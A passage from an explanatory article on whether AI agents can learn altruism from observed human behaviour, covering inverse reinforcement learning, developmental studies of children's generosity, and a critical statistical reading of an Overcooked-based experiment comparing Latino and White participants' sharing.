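# Learning altruism by watching people: what AI agents pick up from observed behaviour, and what that shows about their values

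## What it means to learn a value from behaviour

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to have machines acquire human values from evidence about people rather than from a written list. The evidence may be survey answers, judgements about which of two outcomes is better, or records of what people did. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, proposed that an AI system could take on the values of the community it works in by watching people, much as a child raised there does. They tested the idea on altruism in an online cooking game.

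Learning a value from behaviour is appealing partly because the value can be hard to specify directly. Programming a machine usually means specifying either the steps of a task or a score for doing it well. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the score can be hard to write too, even for fitting a peg into a hole from camera images, and that tasks involving other people are harder still. Most adults can drive, but few could state the trade-offs they make while driving, and generosity looks like the same sort of skill.

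A record of behaviour shows only what someone did, but people usually use "values" to mean something that explains why they did it. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from this gap.

### Two senses of altruism

In a simple example, two cooks work at separate counters, and each scores points for their own soups. The first has onions within reach, but the second has to walk a long way for them. The first cook puts an onion on the ledge between the counters, which helps the second cook but takes the first a few seconds.

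A camera over the kitchen would record the same movement whatever the first cook's reason for it. The cook may have acted out of concern for someone having a hard time, from habit after years of passing things along in a shared kitchen, or in the hope of a favour next round. The cook could also have misread the instructions and thought that onions belonged on the ledge.

Behavioural altruism is acting in a way that benefits another at a cost to oneself, whatever the motive. All four versions of the cook qualify. Motivational altruism is wanting another's good for that other's sake, and only the concerned cook has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry treats the motivational sense as the normal one and the behavioural sense as a broader usage, in which a mother bear defending her cubs counts as altruistic. Some social scientists narrow the behavioural sense. One definition,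 quoted in the Encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, also requires that the helper have no foreseeable way of getting compensation. This would exclude the cook who expects a favour back but include the confused one, because the definition doesn't depend on the helper's psychology.

Philosophers make "for that other's sake" more exact by separating ultimate from instrumental desires. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. The second desire is instrumental, since it exists only because of the first. A cook who wants the neighbour to have an onion may likewise want it as a means to a returned favour or to relief from the discomfort of watching someone struggle. Motivational altruism requires that at least part of the motive be an ultimate desire for the other person's well-being.

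By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an act can be altruistic even if concern for others is only part of the motive. A driver who slows down near playing children, both for their sake and for fear of prosecution, still acts altruistically. An altruistic motive doesn't require a sacrifice either. A sick man who phones the box office so that somebody can use his ticket has the motive but gives up nothing, whereas the confused cook makes a sacrifice without an altruistic motive. Some moral motives are also not altruistic. A person might return a book because they promised to, or a cook might share an onion because the layout of the kitchen seemed unfair.

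### Policies and rewards

Computer scientists describe an agent's behaviour with two objects, the first of which is a policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, where a state is a situation the agent can be in. The mapping may fix one action for each state or give a probability to each available action. For example, a policy might include the rule "with an onion in hand and the other cook waiting, share one time in four".

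A reward function assigns a number to situations or actions, and the agent acts to maximise the total. In chess, the function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because the total counts, a good agent will accept a low reward now for higher rewards later, just as a cook fetches onions before there is any soup. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to get a policy from a reward function. The agent acts, observes the resulting state and reward, adjusts its policy and tries again, often over many thousands of simulated rounds.

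Mathematically, a reward is only a score, and it can depend on anything the designer can measure, including how many soups the other cook delivers. The method therefore doesn't build in selfishness, although the word "reward" can suggest a treat for the agent. If an agent's total reward is its own points plus some multiple of the other cook's, the multiple is its altruism weight, written λ. A negative λ makes the agent spiteful, zero makes it selfish, and a positive λ makes it altruistic.

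### Copying the act or inferring the reward

An agent that learns from demonstrations can try to learn "how" an expert solves a task or "why" the expert behaves that way, a distinction Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) make in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to copy how people act. The designer collects pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrators, the people whose behaviour the agent observes, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation, much as one might train a model to label photographs. The method does not model the demonstrators' goals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is meant to capture why they act as they do. It searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning then uses that function to produce a policy.

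Suppose a group of cooks faced the same choice 400 times, each time holding an onion while the other cook waited, and shared it 100 times. A cloned agent stores the frequency as a 0.25 probability of sharing in this state. An IRL agent stores how much each action is worth, and the frequency can be calculated from those values. The softmax, or logit, rule usually links the two. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find this rule at the centre of both the economics and the machine-learning literature. In its simplest form, the odds of one action over another equal the exponential of the difference in their worth. The cooks kept the onion three times as often as they shared it, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so the agent records keeping as worth about 1.1 points more than sharing.

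So far, the two agents hold the same information in different units. They can behave differently once the reward is a sum over features of the situation. Suppose each second of a cook's own time lowers the reward by half a point, sharing takes four seconds longer than keeping, and the other cook's having an onion is worth some unknown amount *b*. Then *b* − 2 = −1.1, so *b* is 0.9. In a kitchen where sharing takes only one extra second, the IRL agent values sharing 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points above keeping, and it shares about 60% of the time. The cloned agent has no data on a one-second detour, so it will either keep sharing 25% of the time or do whatever its model happens to produce for an unfamiliar input.

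That weakness of cloning is well known. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how a small deviation takes the agent into a state that no demonstrator visited, where it errs again, so its gap from the expert's path grows with the square of the task's length. One remedy is to let the agent act and have the expert label the states it reaches. Still, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a model that has learned the patterns in an expert's behaviour can often cope with new cases of similar structure.

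IRL also has a drawback, which matters more for altruism than for driving. Unlike cloning, it assumes that the demonstrators were pursuing a reward, so it will find a reward for whatever they did. If half the cooks who used the ledge were confused, their onions raise the inferred value of sharing as much as the onions of cooks who wanted to help.

### Matching the demonstrators' visits

The most widely used family of IRL methods goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The central idea is to adjust the reward until the agent visits situations as often as the demonstrators did. For a situation *s*, the adjustment is

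$$\Delta r(s) \;\propto\; \mu_D(s) - \mu_r(s)$$

where μ_D(*s*) is how often the demonstrators were in *s*, and μ_r(*s*) is how often an agent acting on the current reward *r* would be there.

The procedure starts with an arbitrary reward function and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for it. The program then works out where that policy would take the agent and compares the result with the record of the demonstrators' behaviour. Suppose the demonstrators left an onion on the ledge in 25 rounds out of 100 and the agent does so in 10. The program raises the reward for "onion on the ledge" and finds a new policy. If the agent now leaves an onion there in 40 rounds, the program lowers the reward. It repeats these steps until the counts agree. Oliveira and colleagues used a later version of this method, in which the difference between how often the demonstrators and the agent visit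 each state is the error signal for training a neural network that computes the reward.

Many mixtures of paths through a task can produce the same visit counts, and some favour particular paths for no reason found in the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with "maximum entropy", meaning the one that is as spread out as the counts allow. Paths with equal reward then get equal probability, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. This suits human demonstrators, who seldom act optimally, because the model can treat an odd detour as a random slip, where a stricter method would find no sensible reward that fits.

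They tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxis, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. Without asking the drivers about their preferences, they learned what the drivers as a group gave up to avoid particular kinds of turns and roads. On trips kept out of training, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of its distance on average, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe a later application of the method to Google Maps that drew on 110 million trips.

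If the demonstrators' true reward is a weighted sum of the features that the designer listed, then an agent that matches their feature counts earns as much of that reward as they do. Ziebart and colleagues observe that this holds "regardless of the actual reward weights". The result guarantees that the agent performs as well as the demonstrators on the same task, but because it holds for any weights, it doesn't show that the agent has found theirs.

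### What "without explicit instruction" leaves to the designer

Oliveira and colleagues describe the learning in their experiment as implicit, which means that no programmer states a rule such as "help a player who is worse off" or writes a bonus for helping into the reward. People don't supply verdicts for the machine to learn from either, whereas the Moral Machine project asked the public to judge dilemmas facing self-driving cars.

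The designer still influences what an IRL agent learns, because the agent can attach reward only to what its inputs describe, and the designer chooses those inputs. For the cooking game, Oliveira and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose a description of 18 numbers, then adjusted it based on training results. The description includes the agent's position relative to the stove, whether there is an onion on the bridge between the kitchens, and whether the other player has one. Without information about the bridge or the other player, the agent would have had little basis for learning to value generosity. The researchers also cut the recordings into short stretches, each running from picking up an onion to putting it down, and labelled each stretch by where the onion ended up. They sorted the data by the ethnic group that participants reported, and so chose whose behaviour an agent would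 learn from.

Designers can also supply a list of named values before learning starts, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method then learns from demonstrations what each value means in a given setting and how heavily each person weighs it. They object that when agents merely imitate, nobody can explain the resulting behaviour in terms of ethical principles. The drawback of their approach is that somebody must decide beforehand which values to include.

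### Four claims an experiment might support

"The agent learned altruism" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that would support them differs.

| Claim | Content | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The agent helps about as often as the demonstrators did, in the situations they faced | Comparison with demonstrations kept out of training |
| Transfer | The tendency carries over to situations absent from the training data | Tests in changed settings, with no further training |
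| Concern | The helping rests on weight given to another's welfare | Cases that separate the other's welfare from whatever usually accompanies it |
| Justification | The agent ought to have this value | Moral argument about whom to help, how much and at whose expense |

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) grade research on travel behaviour in a similar way in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. Testing a model on held-out trips measures how well it predicts, and testing it in changed settings measures how well it generalises. They require an intervention, or data whose true parameters the researcher already knows, to show that the model has recovered what travellers care about.

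Reproducing the observed behaviour does not show that an agent has learned a value that will transfer to new situations, because reward functions that agree on every observed situation can disagree elsewhere. In the invented kitchen, suppose each second of the cook's time subtracts 0.2 points instead of 0.5. The same record of 100 shares in 400 now gives *b* − 0.8 = −1.1, so *b* is −0.3. Both reward functions fit the demonstrations perfectly, but in the kitchen with the one-second detour, the first produces sharing 60% of the time and the second 38%. The second function also treats it as slightly bad for the other cook to have an onion, so the agent shares only because of the randomness in its choices. An agent that matches the training task perfectly could therefore be generous or mildly spiteful.

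If the agent keeps helping in new settings, it has something like a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones it has not yet met. Concern for the other player would explain that tendency, but so would a lasting expectation of returned favours or a reward for moving objects towards other players. Designers can inspect the agent's reward function, which nobody can do with a person, but a positive number beside "other player has onion" is a reward for where an onion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what well-being consists in from the means to it, and an onion is at best a means. When three seconds remain in the game, an onion is no use to anyone, so an agent that gave weight to the other cook's welfare would stop handing onions over, while an agent rewarded for the onion's location would continue.

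An organism may come to desire another's good because having that desire brought it rewards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz count this as altruism, though of a "non-classical" kind with a taint of egoism in its origin. If they are right, a sceptic cannot rule out concern for others in an AI agent just because it was trained by reward, though such training gives no reason to suppose that the concern is there.

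Real concern would not settle whether the agent ought to have the value, either. A person can act from an altruistic motive, be mistaken about what benefits the other person, and do something she ought not to have done. Learning from observation adds another problem, because the visit-matching rule raises the reward for whatever the demonstrators did. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning this way could absorb stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination where these are common in the group it watches. Even for a widely admired trait like generosity, the observed behaviour shows only how often people give. If one group of cooks hands over one onion in four and another group hands over one in seven, IRL can fit a reward function to each group, but neither fit is evidence about how much a cook should give.

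## Do children learn generosity by watching others?

The proposal to teach AI agents altruism by letting them watch people is based on a comparison with how children learn. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist and co-author of the cooking-game study, said in a University of Washington press release that the values children learn are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, a news item from I-LABS, the institute Meltzoff co-directs, describes learning from observed behaviour as "the same way that children learn".

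Experiments support the idea that watching a model changes how much children give, though not for every child or every kind of model. It is much less clear whether watching matters more than instruction. Some children help others before anyone in the laboratory has shown them how.

### Infants who gave away fruit

Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, reported the finding that inspired the cooking-game study. They tested whether 96 Seattle-area infants, about 19 months old, would give food to a man they had just met. From behind a table, the man held up a piece of fruit, such as a slice of banana or half a grape. With half the infants, he seemed to drop it by accident onto a tray on the infant's side, then reached for it unsuccessfully for 20 seconds. With the others, he tossed it onto the tray on purpose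 and did not try to get it back. He never asked for the fruit, and whatever the infant did, he said only "Ah, interesting."

In the first experiment, 14 of 24 infants handed over at least one piece of fruit when the man reached for it, and 1 of 24 did so when he didn't. The researchers then repeated the test with infants who were due for a meal. These infants had gone an average of 2.2 hours without eating, compared with 1.3 hours in the first experiment. This time, 9 of 24 gave the man fruit when he reached for it, and none of the other 24 did when he didn't. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave fruit to the reaching man gave him all four pieces.

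The link to culture comes from a questionnaire that the parents filled in. The share of trials in which infants gave fruit was about 31 percentage points higher for those with an Asian or Hispanic/Latino background than for other infants, and about 14 points higher for those with siblings than for those without. The first figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 51 points. It is also based on very few children, as parents listed four of the 96 infants as Asian alone and six as Hispanic or Latino. Barragan and colleagues urge caution because the numbers are so small, and note that they didn't collect data on socio-economic status.

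The researchers deliberately did not demonstrate giving during the test, yet 14 of the 48 infants who saw the man reach gave him fruit on the first trial. The study therefore shows that many 19-month-olds give without a demonstration. Children from some backgrounds gave more, and the researchers speculate that this is because of what those children had watched others do. But this is only a correlation, and nobody recorded what the infants had seen at home.

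*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* also questions whether the infants were sharing at all. The man had dropped the fruit and signalled that he wanted it back, so the test looks more like helping someone reach an object than giving up something of one's own. A follow-up by Barragan and Meltzoff (2021), *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, partly answers this. Parents of 96 new infants brought their child's favourite toy and drinking cup, and the man dropped those instead. Nineteen of 48 infants gave him at least one of their own things when he reached for it, compared with none of the 48 for whom he had tossed it away. When the researchers combined both samples, the difference by family background fell to 23 points, so the association was probably weaker among the new infants. Barragan and Meltzoff call these data correlational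 and suggest experiments that would change infants' interactions at home.

### Deeds against words

*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Bryan, 1968) tested whether watching an adult affects children's generosity by controlling what each of 91 children saw. The adult either donated gift certificates to the needy or refused to, and also urged charity, urged greed or made neutral conversation. The study used every combination of words and deeds, so some children heard an adult urge charity but saw the same adult refuse to donate. The children were then left alone with certificates they had won in a bowling game. More of them donated if the adult had donated. The adult's words had no effect, and neither did the hypocrisy. The amount donated did not differ significantly between the groups, so the example mainly affected whether a child gave anything.

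J. Philippe Rushton ran a larger experiment of this kind in 1975, with 140 children aged seven to eleven. The Dish's *The Kids Are All Righteous* (2014) quotes the psychologist Adam Grant's summary of it. The children first watched a teacher figure play a game generously or selfishly and then preach giving, taking or neither. They then won tokens that they could keep or donate to a child in poverty. Those who had watched a selfish adult gave fewer tokens, even when the adult had just recommended giving.

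Rushton tested the children again eight weeks later. *Learned Generosity* (Ben-Ner, List and colleagues, 2015) reports that the adult's example still made a difference, and that the preaching, which had shown no effect on the day, now did too. That the example's effect lasted is good evidence that the children were doing more than following the mood in the room. The delayed effect of the preaching counts against the "caught, not taught" slogan, and an experimenter who tested the children only on the first day would have missed it. Rushton nevertheless came to believe, based on later research, that children learn generosity from what a model does and not from what the model says.

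Not every experiment found that watching was enough to get children to give. In *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, White (1967) compared watching someone give with practising giving. He concluded that watching alone does not work when children have a reasonable amount to lose.

Children also seem reluctant to give away more than half, even after watching a model do so. James Bryan and N. H. Walbek's *The Impact of Words and Deeds Concerning Altruism upon Children* (1970) is one of several studies in which the adult gave away more than half and the children, on average, still gave less than half. In *Give as I give* (2016), Blake, Corbit and colleagues review this work and identify two experiments in which children did give more than half. In one, an adult told the children that they "should" give, and in the other, the experimenter praised the model for giving.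 Both experiments added a judgement about giving that a recording of the behaviour alone would not include.

### Copying a parent in Boston and in rural India

Blake and colleagues suspected that the reluctance to give away more than half might be a Western habit. They tested 163 parent–child pairs in the Boston area and 154 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, in southeast India, with children aged three to eight. Each parent divided ten sweets between themselves and someone else. Some children watched their parent give away nine sweets or one, as the experimenters had privately asked the parent to do. In a control group, the parent decided behind a screen. The children then divided ten sweets of their own where nobody could see.

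| What the children did | Boston | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more than five, having seen no model | 8% | 7% |
| Gave more than five after the parent gave nine | 7% | 43% |
| Gave exactly one, having seen no model | 2% | 0% |
| Gave exactly one after the parent gave one | 25% | 43% |

A stingy parent lowered giving in both places, but a generous parent raised it only in India. The control groups in the two places gave similar amounts, so the Indian children weren't simply more generous to begin with. Indian children followed their parents in either direction only from about age five, when children there start school. Peter Blake has told the John Templeton Foundation that it seems "almost impossible" to prompt children to give more than half, which fits the results for the Boston children well.

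Blake and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true. Parents in the Indian villages put more weight on obedience to elders, so children there may copy whatever a parent does because they see it as the way things are done. A local emphasis on generosity may also make a generous example easier to accept, while American children, who know the rule of equal shares by age three, treat half as the limit. Children could copy a parent for either reason without coming to care more about whoever got the sweets. In India, 29% of the children who saw a parent give nine sweets gave exactly nine themselves, which looks more like following a rule than responding to another child's needs.

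Ben-Ner and colleagues put this possibility into a formula. If a child gives away *g* stickers and keeps *c*, and has just seen an adult give *ĝ*, the child's satisfaction is

$$U(g, c) - \alpha\,|g - \hat{g}|$$

where *U* is what the child would feel without any example to follow, and α is the discomfort of being one sticker away from the adult's choice. Suppose a girl with six stickers would give one if left to herself. Giving a second would lower *U* by 2 points and a third by another 4, and α is 3. After seeing an adult give four, she gives the second sticker, because it costs her 2 and spares her 3, but she keeps the third. Her own taste for giving, *U*, is the same as before. If she later faces the choice with no adult's example in mind, the formula predicts that she goes back to giving one.

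Their experiment fits this pattern of partial copying. In a low-income suburb of Chicago, 147 children, nearly all aged three to five, each divided six stickers with an unknown child, and their parents separately divided six dollars with an unknown adult. The choices parents and children made on their own were almost uncorrelated. After seeing an adult's choice, children moved towards that choice unless they had started with an even split, and they responded to a stranger about as much as to a parent. So an adult's example could influence the children in the moment, but three to five years at home had not made them resemble their parents on this measure. Rushton's eight-week result suggests that an example can affect older children for longer, though they may just have remembered what the adult did.

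### From the laboratory to the home

*Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) gives the best overall estimate of how much watching someone help affects people's own helpfulness. It pools 88 studies with 25,354 participants, not all of them children. People who had seen someone help were more helpful afterwards by 0.45 of a standard deviation. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, the average person who saw someone help was more helpful than about two-thirds of those who did not. The paper also discusses publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, so the true effect could be smaller.

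According to UT Austin's *Cooperation Can Be Contagious Particularly When People See the Benefit for Others*, participants who had watched someone help often helped in different ways and helped different people. The researchers explain this partly by "goal contagion", in which the observer adopts the aim behind the act, such as care for someone's well-being. This is the best support in the human literature for the hope that a learner takes more from a demonstration than the movements. But the pooled results are also consistent with less generous motives, because the effect was larger when observers could help the person they had watched in return, and when that person had been rewarded for helping.

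Evidence from ordinary homes suggests that parents encourage children to give more by talking about giving than by setting an example. In *Raising Charitable Children*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a nationally representative survey of American families that recorded whether children and their parents gave to charity and whether the parents talked to the children about giving. Simply comparing families would mislead, because generous children may prompt their parents to act differently. Ben-Ner and colleagues saw signs of this in Chicago, where parents of more generous children gave more when they knew the child would see. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues therefore compared the same child at two dates, and compared changes between siblings. On the assumptions they find most reasonable, talking about giving raised the probability that a child gave by at least 13 percentage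 points. They found no evidence that the parents' own giving had an effect, except among girls who were not African-American.

This is a serious problem for a strong version of Meltzoff's claim, but it doesn't refute it. The survey recorded whether parents gave, but a child may never notice a cheque or an online donation. Comparing the same child at two dates also shows only the effect of a change in the parents' giving, so it would miss the influence of parents who gave steadily throughout the child's life.

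### Helping without a model

Some psychologists doubt that children need to learn to help at all. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 18-month-olds handed back a clothespin that an adult hanging up towels had dropped and could not reach. Young chimpanzees also helped in similar tasks, as long as the object wasn't food. In *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (2013), Warneken and Tomasello found that two-year-olds helped a stranger about as much whether or not a parent was there to encourage them.

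Other findings fit this view. *The effect of language on prosocial behaviors in preschool children* cites evidence that infants help unfamiliar adults from about 14 months, and that neither praise nor rewards make toddlers help more. It also describes a study that measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. Their pupils shrank by the same amount whether the child or someone else helped the person in need. This is some of the better evidence that children that age care about the person in need, since a child who wanted only praise or the pleasure of taking part would have been less satisfied when someone else helped.

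Studies of children in the same age range have also found evidence of learning. Nils Schuhmacher and colleagues reported in 2019 that 16-month-olds help more after a demonstration. Rodolfo Barragan and Carol Dweck argued in 2014 that simple back-and-forth play is enough to trigger benevolence in children. Their claim complicates the infant studies, because the man in the fruit experiment played with each infant for about five minutes before he dropped anything. Ben-Ner and colleagues add that a 21-month-old has already received plenty of messages from parents, so those messages may have influenced helping that looks spontaneous in a laboratory.

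Culture seems to have less effect than one might expect on when children start helping. Parents in Germany and urban Brazil stress a child's own choices, while those in rural Brazil and India stress social obligation. Callaghan and Corbit (2017), in *Early prosocial development across cultures*, report that children nevertheless began helping at similar ages and helped about as much. Sharing sweets in Blake's study, however, meant giving something up, and children in the two cultures behaved differently from about age five. These findings may mean that children need little teaching to help when it takes little sacrifice, while the people around them have more influence over how much they will give up, and for whom.

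### How watching could produce concern

In 2009, a group of neuroscientists proposed that altruistic acts can come from the ordinary ways people learn about rewards, such as habit. Suppose two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. Exploiting brings a larger reward in any single round, but over many rounds both do better by cooperating. After enough rewarding rounds, the brain may store cooperation as a good action without keeping track of why it was good. The person then cooperates even with a stranger they will never meet again, giving something up and gaining nothing in return.

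Watching others offers another route. A learner can simply copy the action, or can try to work out what the other person was after, which is inverse reinforcement learning done by a brain. A skilled cooperator keeps a partner happy because the partner will repay the favour, perhaps months later. Someone who watches for an afternoon sees the partner's happiness but not the repayment, and may conclude that the happiness was the goal. The value of an action *a* to the learner is then

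$$V(a) = p(s \mid a)\,V(s)$$

where *s* is the partner's being happy, *p*(*s* | *a*) is the chance that the action brings this about, and *V*(*s*) is the worth that the learner has attached to it. The demonstrator had an instrumental desire for the partner's happiness, and the learner acquires an ultimate one.

If this is right, children could learn real concern by watching people who have none, and a learner's altruism would be poor evidence about the motives of the people it watched. But the proposal was mainly theoretical. The neuroscientists acknowledged that researchers had barely studied this kind of inference in social games, and that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an observer has copied an action or inferred a goal.

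### What children get besides examples

Parents usually explain and react to what their children see, and correct them, so the children find out which of the things they have seen and done were wrong. The agents in the cooking-game experiment received no such guidance, although developers can train language models on reasons as well as examples. Adam Grant, drawing on reviews of the research, writes that parents raise caring children by expressing disappointment at bad behaviour, explaining how it affected others and showing how to put it right. Ben-Ner and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Martin Hoffman, which similarly found that altruistic ten- and eleven-year-olds tended to have one parent who communicated altruistic values, and a parent whose discipline directed attention to the victim and suggested an apology or repair. These findings are associations and may partly reflect the children's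 own temperaments.

Children may also start with some concern for others. An earlier experiment had found that toddlers look happy when they give, but they might just have enjoyed following instructions. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* tested 134 toddlers aged about 16 to 24 months, who received treats and were told at different points to give one to a puppet or to themselves. Giving to the puppet made them happier, although they were following an instruction in both cases. Such a child already finds it rewarding when someone else gets a treat, and can use examples to learn when to give and how much. An inverse reinforcement learning agent starts without that preference and has to learn it from the recordings.

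## The cooking-game experiment

Between November 2021 and September 2022, 300 adults in the United States played a simplified online version of the video game *Overcooked*. In the commercial game, chefs try to fill orders before time runs out. Carroll, Shah and Ho built a research version to study how well AI agents work with people (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Oliveira and colleagues adapted the idea to study giving.

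Oliveira's team mainly changed the scoring. In the version described in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), both players earn the same reward whenever either of them serves a soup, so a player who hands over an onion also helps themselves. Oliveira's team gave each player a separate kitchen and a separate score, so handing over an onion helped only the other player.

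### Two kitchens and a bridge

To make a soup, a player puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it and takes it to a delivery point, which earns 10 points. The player on the left has onions close to the stove, but the player on the right has to walk much further for them. The left player can pass onions to the right player across a square between the kitchens, called the "cooperation bridge", but doing so takes time that the left player could have used to make soup. Both scores and the clock stay on the screen.

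After a tutorial, each participant played three 60-second rounds. In Rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easier kitchen on the left. The player on the right was a bot, though participants didn't know this. Every time the bot walked past the bridge empty-handed, it called for help, and an exclamation mark appeared at the bridge.

In Round 2, the participant and the bot swapped sides. The software randomly gave half the participants a bot that left onions on the bridge for them and the others a bot that never shared. Participants earned a flat $2 for about ten minutes, so sharing an onion could lower their score but not their pay.

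### How much people shared

In Round 1, the 110 Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, or about one onion for every four soups. The 190 White participants shared 0.14, or about one for every seven. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such studies (F = 11.81).

Whether a gap of 0.10 onions per soup is large depends on how much people within each group differ. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants. Dividing the gap by the typical standard deviation gives an effect size, Cohen's *d*, of about 0.4. The paper reports a *d* of 0.28, but for the difference between Round 1 and Round 3.

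A *d* of 0.4 means that the amounts shared by individuals in the two groups overlap widely. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The F value implies that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, and the rest is variation among people within the same group.

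Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a University of Washington feature, calls the altruistic responses "far more pronounced" among Latino participants, which overstates a difference of this size. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) is more careful, describing the differences as group-level and cautioning against categorising individuals. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that a company could fine-tune a model to learn a culture's values before deploying it there. But because the two groups overlap, a model tuned to the average of either would be a poor guide to what any one member would do.

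The measure is rough, because a player can't do much in 60 seconds. Only half the participants delivered a soup or provided help more than ten times across all three rounds, so each person's Round 1 score is based on a handful of events. The score also depends on cooking speed, so slow cooks can look more generous than fast ones. A player who shares one onion scores 0.5 if they deliver two soups, but 0.25 if they deliver four.

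### One minute of being helped

The random assignment in Round 2 gives the study its best evidence about what causes people to share. Participants who had received onions from the bot shared about twice as many per soup in Round 3 as they had in Round 1 (F = 26.89), while those whose bot had kept its onions shared about as much as before (F = 0.61).

Oliveira and colleagues tested each half against its own earlier behaviour but did not report a direct comparison between the halves. This leaves a gap, because a significant change and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. A rough calculation suggests that the difference here was comfortably significant. The square roots of the F values give the size of each change in standard errors, about 5.2 and 0.8. If the halves were equally variable, the changes differed by at least (5.2 − 0.8)/√2, or about 3.1 standard errors.

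The effect of being helped was probably larger than the difference between the cultural groups. The Round 1 average across all 300 participants was about 0.18 onions per soup, so doubling it would add about 0.18, compared with the gap of 0.10 between Latino and White participants. Latino participants still tended to share more in Round 3, but the gap was statistically significant only in Round 1.

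Round 2 cannot show whether participants were following the bot's example or returning a favour, because those who saw the bot share also received its onions. The researchers trained the AI agents only on Round 1, before anyone had been given onions.

### What else differed between the groups

The two groups differed in more than ethnic background, most obviously in the proportion of men.

| | Latino participants | White participants |
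|---|---|---|
| Number | 110 | 190 |
| Men | 48% | 22% |
| Average age | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Politics: left / centre / right | 55% / 21% / 25% | 43% / 41% / 16% |
| Onions shared per soup in Round 1 (standard deviation) | 0.24 (0.28) | 0.14 (0.21) |

Men shared more than women in Round 1, so we would expect a group with more men to share more, whatever its culture. It is hard to work out how much of the gap between the Latino and White groups this explains. In a supplement, Oliveira and colleagues say men shared "about 10% more" than women, but also that this effect was twice the difference between the cultural groups. The two statements can't both be literally true, because the Latino average was about 70% above the White average.

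Suppose "10%" means 0.10 onions per soup, and that men shared that much more than women. The proportion of men differed by 26 percentage points between the groups, so gender would produce a gap of about 0.026 onions, a quarter of the observed gap. If men shared 0.20 onions more, double the raw difference between the groups, gender would account for about half of the gap.

After controlling for age, gender and political orientation, the researchers still found that Latino participants shared significantly more, though they don't give the adjusted difference. They don't describe adjusting the training recordings in the same way, so one agent learned from a group that was 78% women and the other from a group that was nearly half men. Part of the difference between the agents may reflect differences in how men and women in this sample played.

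The study also did not measure culture directly. Participants reported their own backgrounds, and the researchers used "Latino" for anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. They explain the gap by saying that Latino Americans tend to put more weight on group harmony and see themselves as more connected to others. That claim comes from earlier research, and they did not test whether the participants who held such views were the ones who shared.

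The researchers recruited 203 participants through Prolific, 59 through Positly and 38 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all websites where people sign up for online tasks. They chose the final sample size based on the effect in the first 100 participants. They probably included those 100 in the final test too, which would make a chance finding somewhat more likely, but this alone would rarely produce a result as strong as the one they report.

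The lack of a financial cost is a more serious limitation. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) had 756 Mechanical Turk workers play four standard economic games, either for up to $1 or with nothing at stake. They concluded that experiments on the platform are comparable to those in a laboratory, even with very low stakes. This is some reassurance about online participants, but players in the cooking game had no money at stake. Oliveira's team acknowledges that this may have widened the gap between the groups, which could change if players were paid for each soup.

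### Turning the recordings into training data

The researchers extracted 2,958 "traces" from the Round 1 recordings. Each trace starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. The researchers removed the moments when the participant's chef stood still, so any hesitation over whether to help is missing from the data.

In 476 of the traces, or 16%, the onion went to the bridge. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the averages from the human study. A soup takes three onions, so a player who shares 0.24 onions per soup gives away at most 0.24 of every 3.24 onions, or about 7%. A player who shares 0.14 gives away at most about 4%.

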